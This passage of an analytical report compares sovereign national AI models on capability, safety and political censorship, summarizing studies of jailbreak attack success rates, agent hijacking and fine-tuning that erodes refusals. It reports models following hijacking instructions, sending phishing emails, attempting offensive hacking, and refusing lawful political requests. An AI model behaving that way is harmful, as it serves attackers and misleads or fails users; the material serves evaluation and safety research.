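A shortage of chips is a more likely explanation for these weaknesses than a shortage of Russian text, since Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl. Sanctions have barred Nvidia's best chips from Russia since 2022. According to bne IntelliNews, companies imported thousands of servers through unofficial channels in 2024 but only dozens in 2026. For comparison, SK Telecom used up to 1,536 chips for A.X K1, which would fill about 190 standard servers.

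Money and electricity are also scarce. Russian companies together plan to spend $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion on AI hardware, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned capital spending of at least $635 billion in 2026. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, but the second is more than 250 times the first, and no reasonable adjustment would close that gap. Power companies around Moscow, where most of the developers work, have been refusing to connect new data centers.

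Russia's new AI law could help domestic developers by reserving some government work for approved models. This is the most plausible way for localization-style rules to support a national model, because it can guarantee the model customers even if foreign rivals are better. But it doesn't get developers more chips. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, argued that the law would entrench Sberbank and Yandex and predicted that it would make Russia fall further behind.

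### China: the hard case

China has strict rules on data exports and training data, yet its companies make the strongest open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed American ones.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored within a point of Claude Sonnet 5 on the Jais team's Arabic exams and had the highest scripture score in the table, although no Chinese localization law supplies Arabic text. Qwen3 covered 119 languages and dialects, and Qwen3.5 covers 201.

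DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model of December 2024 from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. About two-thirds of the sovereign models trained from scratch in the CNAS index have fewer than 70 billion. Few Chinese developers disclose the exact mix of languages in their training data, but DeepSeek reported that the corpus for its earlier V2 model had about 12% more Chinese text than English.

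Other countries' use of Chinese models is further evidence of the models' quality. Almost no sovereign projects used them before 2025, but by mid-2026 CNAS had found them in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE had used Qwen, and Kazakhstan had built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI. Price and open licenses also attract these countries, but Llama and Gemma were available on similar terms.

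China's success refutes the strong claim that strict localization rules prevent a country from building good models. There are two reasons it doesn't refute the weaker claim that localization makes models worse.

Localization laws restrict the export of data, so Chinese developers such as Alibaba can still train on foreign text. Any effects of lost data should therefore appear mainly in foreign companies' models. For example, an American medical model might work less well in Shanghai. Chinese developers would suffer more from other countries' laws, such as the American limits on bulk health data, than from their own.

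Nobody can observe the models China would have built under looser rules. Rejecting a source because more than 5% of it is illegal or unhealthy might deprive a model of some knowledge that its developers make up for elsewhere. Good overall scores show that any loss is tolerable, but a small loss in particular subjects could easily go unnoticed.

China also has advantages that few other countries share. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that China has about 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that all other countries except the United States have about 10% combined. China has a huge domestic market, experienced engineers and several rich technology companies that compete with each other. Russia has strict data rules but lacks those advantages, and its developers download Chinese models.

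### How much depends on data?

The Jais models help separate the effect of data from the effects of size and method because one team published results for several versions.

Language data clearly matters. The team took K2 Horizon models and trained them further, mostly on Arabic. The main stage used 201.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the amount used to train most of the original models. Average scores on Arabic tests rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model. Some of the gain came from later fine-tuning, which included training on the kind of Arabic instructions used in one of the team's own tests.

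Almost none of this required exclusive national records. Natural Arabic web pages and literature made up 19% of the main stage, and machine-translated or computer-generated text, some of it in English, made up 44%. Another quarter repeated material from K2 Horizon's training to preserve the models' existing abilities. *Jais 3* explains that there was far too little natural Arabic text for the planned amount of training. A country can apparently use public text and a good translation system to greatly improve a model's command of the national language.

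Larger models also tend to score higher, but the gains shrink as size increases. All six Jais 3 models were trained on the same main-stage data. On the Arabic exams, the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 70.4, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.2, and the 375-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. The smallest model had also been trained on far less text before the Arabic training began, which explains some of the difference.

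Better methods can matter more than size. The older Jais 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 80.7 on those exams, while a Jais 3 model with 3.7 billion parameters scored 83.3. Jais 3 also had a stronger base model, a different training recipe and the ability to reason before answering, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that a government with a fixed budget could gain more from skilled staff and a good base model than from a larger model or a stricter export law.

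These results concern general questions in Arabic. Exclusive data could matter much more for a model that analyzes local medical scans or detects payment fraud, where translated web text cannot replace it.

### When a weaker model is good enough

A national model can be useful for a narrow task without matching the best models overall. The first version of Singapore's SEA-LION, with at most 7 billion parameters, was much worse overall than GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model at the time. But Chavez reports that it was better at recognizing the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages. A company that wanted to sort complaints in Thai or Indonesian might have preferred it, especially because a small model costs less to run.

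The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents that it had good reason not to send to a foreign chatbot. According to CNAS, the fine-tuned model translated those documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

Llama Scout is the right comparison for Apertus because the canton could have run either model on its own servers. Keeping the documents in Switzerland was a reason to choose an open-weight model, but not specifically a Swiss one. If the canton didn't fine-tune Llama Scout on similar documents, some of Apertus's advantage came from its fine-tuning rather than its Swiss origin.

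## Do sovereign models refuse harmful requests less reliably?

Some sovereign models give harmful answers far more often than leading American ones, but a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of whether it will. In a study of models from six countries, the two that performed worst came from a French company and a Swedish research center. Adapting a model to a new language or spending little on safety can weaken its safeguards, even without a data localization law. The available tests compare finished models, so they can't show whether a localization law affected any of them.

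### How well national models know their own countries

Supporters of sovereign models say the models will understand local users better than foreign models do. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim along with the models' safety. It counted a model as sovereign if a domestic organization developed it, used data chosen to reflect the country, and presented it as a national alternative. This broad definition included Alibaba's Qwen, France's Mistral, and models from the South Korean companies Naver and LG, the Thai financial group SCBX and the research center AI Sweden. The paper compared them with two foreign models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.

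The ten models answered 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. Most of the questions came from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of the languages. Its last column gives the score of the small Llama model that SCBX and AI Sweden built their models from.

| Questions about | National model | National model's score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
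|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |

GPT-4o beat the Korean model by about 16 points and the Thai model, Typhoon, by about 27. Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters, so Llama3-8B is a fairer comparison. Llama3-8B did about as well as Typhoon in Thai and about as well as the Nordic model in Norwegian. The extra training in the local language produced no visible gain on these exams.

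Only Qwen beat GPT-4o on its home questions, but Qwen's training data may have included some of those questions. They came from a public Chinese benchmark that Alibaba uses to promote its models. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model also got exactly the same score on them as its 72-billion-parameter model, although the larger model did better in all five other languages.

Fifteen native speakers then rated the models' answers to 30 open questions about local customs on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. The Nordic model averaged 1.8 for cultural fit in Norwegian, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4o. Both Korean companies' models wrongly advised guests to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding.

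National training did help in some cases. Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency in Thai, while Llama3-8B scored 1.0. When the models continued a passage from a well-known Korean novel, the raters gave HyperClovaX 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o 4.3. But only two or three people rated each language, and they often disagreed, so small differences mean little.

### How often the models gave harmful answers

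For the safety test, Chae and colleagues wrote ten harmful requests on five topics, including crime, self-harm and hate speech. They gave each request to nine models, first in plain form and then in 75 adversarial versions, which produced 750 answers per model. They left out GPT-4o and HyperClovaX and added a larger Llama model.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful answers to plain requests | Attack success rate |
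|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | United States | 1 of 10 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | United States | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thailand | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B (LG) | South Korea | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | France | 2 of 10 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 0 of 10 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Sweden | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B (Mistral) | France | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |

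Every sovereign model had at least twice the attack success rate of Llama3-8B. Typhoon's rate was 2.2 times that of the Llama model it was built on, and the Nordic model's was 4.5 times. The Nordic model also gave harmful answers to half of the plain requests, which may be more worrying because making such requests takes no special skill.

The researchers attribute rates from about 32% to 74% to smaller companies with a strong domestic presence and little global reach. That description fits SCBX. It doesn't fit Alibaba, whose small model had the lowest rate in this group, and it doesn't fit Mistral very well, whose small model had the highest. If Alibaba and Mistral don't count as national developers, only three sovereign models remain, with rates of 34.0%, 36.5% and 70.8%.

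Nationality also can't explain why Alibaba's larger model was almost twice as vulnerable as its smaller one. This may be because larger models follow complicated instructions better, including adversarial ones, but the two Llama models don't show this pattern.

Strict data laws don't predict these results either. China restricts data exports much more than France or Sweden, which both apply the GDPR. Yet Qwen2-7B gave harmful answers less than half as often as the French and Swedish models of similar size. Models from three developers are too few to show that strict laws help, but these results don't support the idea that such laws make models less safe.

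An attack success rate can also be misleading as a measure of danger, because a determined person can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.156)^10 = 82%

for Llama3-8B and

1 − (1 − 0.34)^10 = 98%

for Typhoon. Attempts are not really independent, since a model that resists one version of a request will often resist similar ones, so both true figures are probably lower. Still, Typhoon's weaker safeguards matter more for casual misuse than for someone willing to spend an afternoon on it.

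The 750 answers also make the results look more precise than they are. They all come from ten requests, and a model that handled one topic badly could fail on up to 150 answers. One topic was sensitive history, and the score counts a bad history essay the same as practical help with a crime, which does much more damage. The researchers used only one attack tool and acknowledge that another could have changed the ranking.

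All the models date from around 2024 and have since been replaced. Most of their developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check how much of it was local or how much taught the model to refuse. The study includes no Saudi, Indian or Russian model. It attacked models from only one American company, Meta, so the results compare other countries' developers with one unusually well-funded rival.

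### How language training can wear away safeguards

A developer usually teaches a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of harmful requests and suitable answers, which adjusts the model's parameters slightly. A national developer who later trains the model on Thai news and Thai instructions adjusts the same parameters again. If the new data contains no harmful requests, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse them, and it can start to refuse less reliably.

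Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on a widely used set of ordinary instructions raised the share of harmful requests it answered from under 1% to about 16%. Chae and colleagues cite this work to explain why Typhoon and the Nordic model were more vulnerable than Llama3-8B.

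A sovereign model may also refuse harmful requests less reliably because its developer started from a model without safety training and did not add enough safeguards. Meta, for example, releases Llama 3 both as a chat model with safety training and as a plain text predictor without it. Protecting the original safeguards during fine-tuning would not help a developer who starts from the text predictor, because that version has none.

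Researchers have found remedies for both problems that take fairly little effort. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that models became substantially safer when about 3% of their fine-tuning examples, a few hundred in these experiments, were safety examples. Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

Developers can also restore some of a model's safety after fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) calculated how safety training changes a model's parameters and added that change back to models that had lost it. The share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% under one kind of fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% under another. Their experiments included fine-tuning in Chinese and Hindi, and the models kept most of what they had learned.

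A national developer could translate public safety examples or write new ones about local crimes and scams without importing any restricted data, because the requests in them are invented. A localization law would get in the way only if the developer wanted to learn from real conversations held in another country. Lack of attention or money therefore seems a more likely reason for skipping this work than a shortage of lawful data.

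### What this implies for Saudi, Indian and Russian models

Several Russian and Saudi models carry the same risk, because developers such as Yandex and Humain built them by training Chinese models further. Humain plans to do safety training last, which is the right order because Arabic training afterward could undo some of it. India's Sarvam AI, by contrast, built its largest models without a foreign base model, so their only safeguards are Sarvam's own.

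These are inferences from how the developers built the models, not measurements of how often the models refuse. *AraTrust* (Alghamdi et al., 2024), an Arabic benchmark, offers a little direct evidence. Its 522 multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as illegal activities, privacy, offensive language and mental health. GPT-4 did best. AceGPT, which a Saudi university helped to build from Llama 2, and Jais, from the UAE, struggled to reach 60%.

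The benchmark measures whether a model can recognize a safe or truthful answer among several choices. A model could score well and still help with a crime when asked directly. Both regional models were also small and are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models Humain and the Jais team offer today.

A fair test in any of these countries would put the same harmful requests to the national model and the model it was built on, in English and the local language. If the national model refused far fewer requests in both languages, that would suggest the new training had weakened the safeguards. If both models refused reliably in English but equally poorly in the local language, the national model probably inherited the weakness from the original developer's model.

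### The American government's tests of Chinese models

The most detailed safety tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has tested models from several companies, but not every test measured refusals.

| Published | Chinese model | Main comparison models | Finding on refusals |
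|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Much weaker than the American models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | None, since the tests covered capability and cost |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and leading American models, for capability only | Attempted the offensive hacking tasks |

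The first test, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found the largest gap. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8%. In tests of agent hijacking, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulation, some sent phishing emails or gave away login details.

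By 2026, another Chinese company had done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also withstood automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed models.

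GLM-5.2 did much worse on other tests. It never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate, so some of them may have been useless.

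Complying with a hacking task is sometimes reasonable, because security researchers also build attacks to prove that a flaw is real. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. A refusal rate doesn't show whether a developer deliberately accepted the risk of misuse or never considered it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by Britain's AI Security Institute and the American center, states that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. The model completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's limited skill reduced the damage it could do, but that protection will disappear as Chinese models improve.

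### Is the comparison fair?

The center has a conflict of interest because it is part of a government that wants the world to buy American models, and it was testing their competitors. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Some of the center's benchmarks are also private, which keeps companies from training on the questions but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

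In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, software developer Eric Hartford attributes the jailbreak result to a smaller safety budget. He also objects that the center didn't compare DeepSeek with open models such as Llama and Mistral, and argues that open models generally have fewer layers of protection. The center did include one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but Hartford considers it easy to jailbreak too.

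The results from Chae and colleagues support part of Hartford's argument. Mistral's open models did very badly, so weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese models. But Llama 3, which is also open, gave harmful answers much less often than the rest, so releasing the weights alone doesn't explain a high rate. Hartford's point about budgets is plausible and would explain differences between companies in the same country.

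The GLM-5.2 comparison is right for someone choosing between an American service and a Chinese model to download, but it is less suitable for judging how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI tested the American models with the same safeguards as their public versions, which can include separate filters that detect dangerous subjects. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, and it didn't test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run themselves.

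A ministry or bank that runs a national model on its own servers could make it much safer by adding a filter, without retraining the model. Typhoon gave harmful answers to 34% of adversarial requests. If a filter caught 90% of those answers, users would receive harmful answers to only 3.4% of such requests, compared with 15.6% for Llama3-8B without a filter. The 90% is invented, and a real filter might miss the same requests that fool the model.

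Filters protect only the service that uses them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and remove its trained refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results for Chinese models as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse those models. Results for Llama, gpt-oss and any sovereign model whose developer publishes the weights are minimum estimates for the same reason.

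### What developers publish about their own tests

Most Chinese developers publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and nine of those results were available by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

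The companies may have tested many of these models privately. China requires tests before most public chatbots launch, but providers don't have to publish the results. SemiAnalysis also counted every release equally, so a minor variant lowers the percentage as much as a new flagship does. Because the count covers only Chinese companies, it doesn't show whether they disclose less than developers elsewhere.

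Smaller national developers have similar gaps. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or the Nordic model, the two models that did worse than the Llama model they were built from. Alibaba, Mistral, Naver and LG had described safety measures in technical reports, but the researchers could not tell whether those measures applied to later versions. Documentation didn't guarantee good results, since both of Mistral's models had high attack success rates.

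According to CAISI, Z.ai did not publish any results of its own on safeguards for GLM-5.2. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). China's data export rules did not require this delay. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its new skills probably came from later training. A safety result for one version may therefore not hold for the next, even when both share a base model.

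Even when companies publish results, outsiders need to check them. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran other tests, some private, and put it about eight months behind. Those figures concern capability, but a company has just as much reason to choose flattering safety tests.

### One failing company on each of three continents

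Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company practice more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and two of the six categories behind them. "Current harms" includes scores on several safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking and military use. A safety framework is a company's plan for identifying and responding to severe risks.

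| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | China | D− | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | United States | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D− | F |
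| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

One American, one Chinese and one European company failed. The index concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. This is mostly right, although the top four companies are all American and no Chinese company got more than a D−. On the index's scale of 0 to 4.3, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01, almost twice the gap between those averages, so knowing which company built a model is more informative than knowing which country it came from.

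Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than Meta for current harms. They did worse in categories that depend more on what a company discloses, and neither has published a safety framework. The Chinese companies' low overall grades may therefore partly reflect secrecy rather than unsafe models. Companies could also supply evidence by answering a survey, but only Z.ai did so among the three Chinese companies.

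The grades are the judgments of a panel selected by a campaigning nonprofit, and they depend on good planning as well as reliable refusals. They cover none of the national developers in Saudi Arabia, India or Russia. A small institute that adapts Llama for one language might reasonably have no plan for catastrophic risks, but it should still check whether its model refuses to help with crimes.

Mistral ranked last even though the European Union has some of the world's most demanding AI safety legislation, so national rules alone don't easily explain the ratings. The index lists weak benchmark results among Mistral's problems. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to the country's regulations than to any safety leadership of their own. If so, Chinese rules on what models may say made those companies look somewhat safer than they otherwise would have.

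## Do sovereign models answer political questions differently?

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics or slant their answers far more often than American models do, and Russian chatbots often dodge questions about Russian politicians and the war in Ukraine. Most refusals seem to come from fine-tuning and from filters around the chatbot. State-controlled text in training data also makes models, including American ones, friendlier to that state. All of these effects can occur without a data localization law.

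### How researchers locate the filtering

Political filtering can happen in the training data, during fine-tuning or in the software around the deployed model. If censors deleted every account of a protest before a developer collected the training data, the model could not learn about the protest. Fine-tuning and filters around the deployed model can instead suppress what it did learn.

Researchers try to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

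| Comparison | What a difference suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights and the official chatbot | A filter around the service | The company may run a different version |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Few developers publish both versions |
| The same question in two languages | Different text in each language | Fine-tuning and filters can also vary by language |
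| The same request about two countries | Political sensitivity rather than general caution | The result doesn't locate the cause |
| One model given extra training on different texts | The corpus | Extra training only approximates full pretraining |

The wording of a refusal is another clue to its cause. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) attributes error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and refusals in varied wording to fine-tuning. This is a reasonable assumption, although fine-tuning can also teach a model a stock phrase.

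*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answers. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, a gap in the training data can't explain the omission.

### Chinese models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

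When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The error could be censorship or an ordinary mistake.

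The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology can't explain the whole gap between them and the American models. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than that gap. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more.

ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This fits the theory that regulation caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate equally well. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a causal link.

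*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
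| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

For example, Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilize supporters of the government more often than requests to express a favorable opinion of it (53.7% versus 23.6%). Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated some criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organize. The models filtered more broadly, also refusing 42% of requests that only criticized a government. Three of the four could usually tell criticism from organizing when asked to classify the requests, so they weren't simply confusing the two.

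The gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 62 points in English but only about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models evaded more questions in Chinese without openly refusing. These evasions, which an audit that counted only refusals would miss, made up 23% of the models' political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

Some newer models hardly refuse at all but still give slanted answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested nine open-weight models and found that slanted answers were far more common than refusals. Qwen3.5-9B replied to all 16 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Another AI model gave those replies the highest possible score for official framing, and rated answers to matching questions about Western countries as nearly neutral.

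In ordinary commercial work the effect may be tiny. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counted 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models accounted for 15 of the refusals, each refusing the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai. The company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Refusals also depended on which provider's service the researchers used, which suggests that filters outside the model played a role.

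### What the downloaded weights reveal

DeepSeek's filtering is partly in the model itself. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model and gave the same prompts to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave censored answers to only 13.4% of them. DeepSeek therefore probably added much of the filtering during R1's later training. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censored.

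Political filtering in a model's weights can spread to other developers' products. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to smaller models trained on its answers. A company in Riyadh or Bangalore could therefore import Chinese political filtering with a Chinese model, even if it ran the model on its own servers.

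DeepSeek's official app also has server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite R1's answers on sensitive subjects, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The paper reports that researchers edited R1's weights to remove refusals while largely preserving its test scores. If the edited model answers accurately, its training data must have contained at least some of the forbidden information.

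*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also points to fine-tuning. The study adjusted the version of Qwen from before fine-tuning so that its internal activity matched the finished model's on harmless text. The two models still matched on other subjects but diverged on prompts about sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure produced no such divergence in Meta's Llama 2. But an older DeepSeek model reacted unusually to these topics before any fine-tuning, so pretraining may contribute too.

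Chinese regulators have tried to influence both the training data and the content filters. Pan and Xu quote the internet regulator's own account of a 2025 campaign, in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. This account is more direct evidence of state influence than any comparison of refusal rates.

### Russian models

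Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The models refused only 3.3% of the time overall. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and they refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both often gave stock replies, which suggests that they use filters. YandexGPT also refused in varied wording, so fine-tuning probably contributed.

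The researchers also counted how often each model failed to mention an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them. This measure treats a mostly Western group of models as the standard, and the researchers could apply it to only nine of 57 Chinese-born figures because the models' answers about the others overlapped too little.

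A smaller test found that Yandex's assistant, Alice, repeated propaganda. The research group Policy Genome asked Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Alice about seven Russian war narratives, according to Euronews (2026). Policy Genome's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, wrote in The Kyiv Independent that Alice endorsed the Kremlin's position in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English.

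Each of those percentages represents six answers out of seven, so one different answer would change it by 14 points. The European Union funded the research, and Samokhodskyi calls Russian AI a "cognitive weapon", so he is not a neutral observer. But two evaluators scored all 126 answers. Respublica reports that the team also filmed Alice starting an accurate answer about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal. Alice could evidently produce the correct answer, so a filter most likely caused the refusal.

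The two audits seem to disagree about whether Russian chatbots refuse more in Russian or in English. They tested different products at different times, and one asked about politicians while the other asked about claims about the war. Yandex may also have changed its approach under pressure. In 2024 the head of Russia's human rights council complained that Russian chatbots dodged questions about Bucha and eastern Ukraine while ChatGPT answered them (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*, 2024). Former president Dmitry Medvedev had also attacked Yandex over its chatbot's refusals (The Bell, *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*). These complaints suggest that companies refused some questions out of caution rather than on government orders.

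GigaChat's filtering seems to be mostly outside the model. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its developers, states that the API version has a "censorship filter" against inappropriate content. Iva, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran the downloadable GigaChat 3 without the API and asked it 21 sensitive questions about Russia. In Russian, it refused three and slanted three answers toward Russia. Qwen slanted 19 of 21 answers about China toward the Communist Party, in both Chinese and English. Iva had Claude write the questions and judge the answers, and called the check "very quick", so the result needs a proper replication.

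### Does state-controlled text shape a model?

Yang and Roberts's *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) studied the effect of censored text before chatbots became popular. It compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word by numbers based on the words that appear near it. One set came from Chinese Wikipedia and the other from Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication. The two sets associated words such as "democracy" and "election" with very different adjectives. When Yang and Roberts used them to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, the results also differed on political subjects.

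Developers had a practical reason to use the censored encyclopedia, which by 2019 had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia. China had blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since 2015. After an earlier block, even people outside mainland China contributed less to it because they had fewer readers. Censorship therefore changed the available text without any rule about where companies store data.

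In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from the web, for long passages from news that the Chinese state had written or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, and in 3% to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

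The researchers then gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on different Chinese texts. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China democratic. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, so the same number of articles might affect a Chinese model less.

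American chatbots show signs of the same influence. In a blind test, people judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China to be more favorable to the government than its English ones 75.3% of the time. For other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, American models answering in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government where the press was less free.

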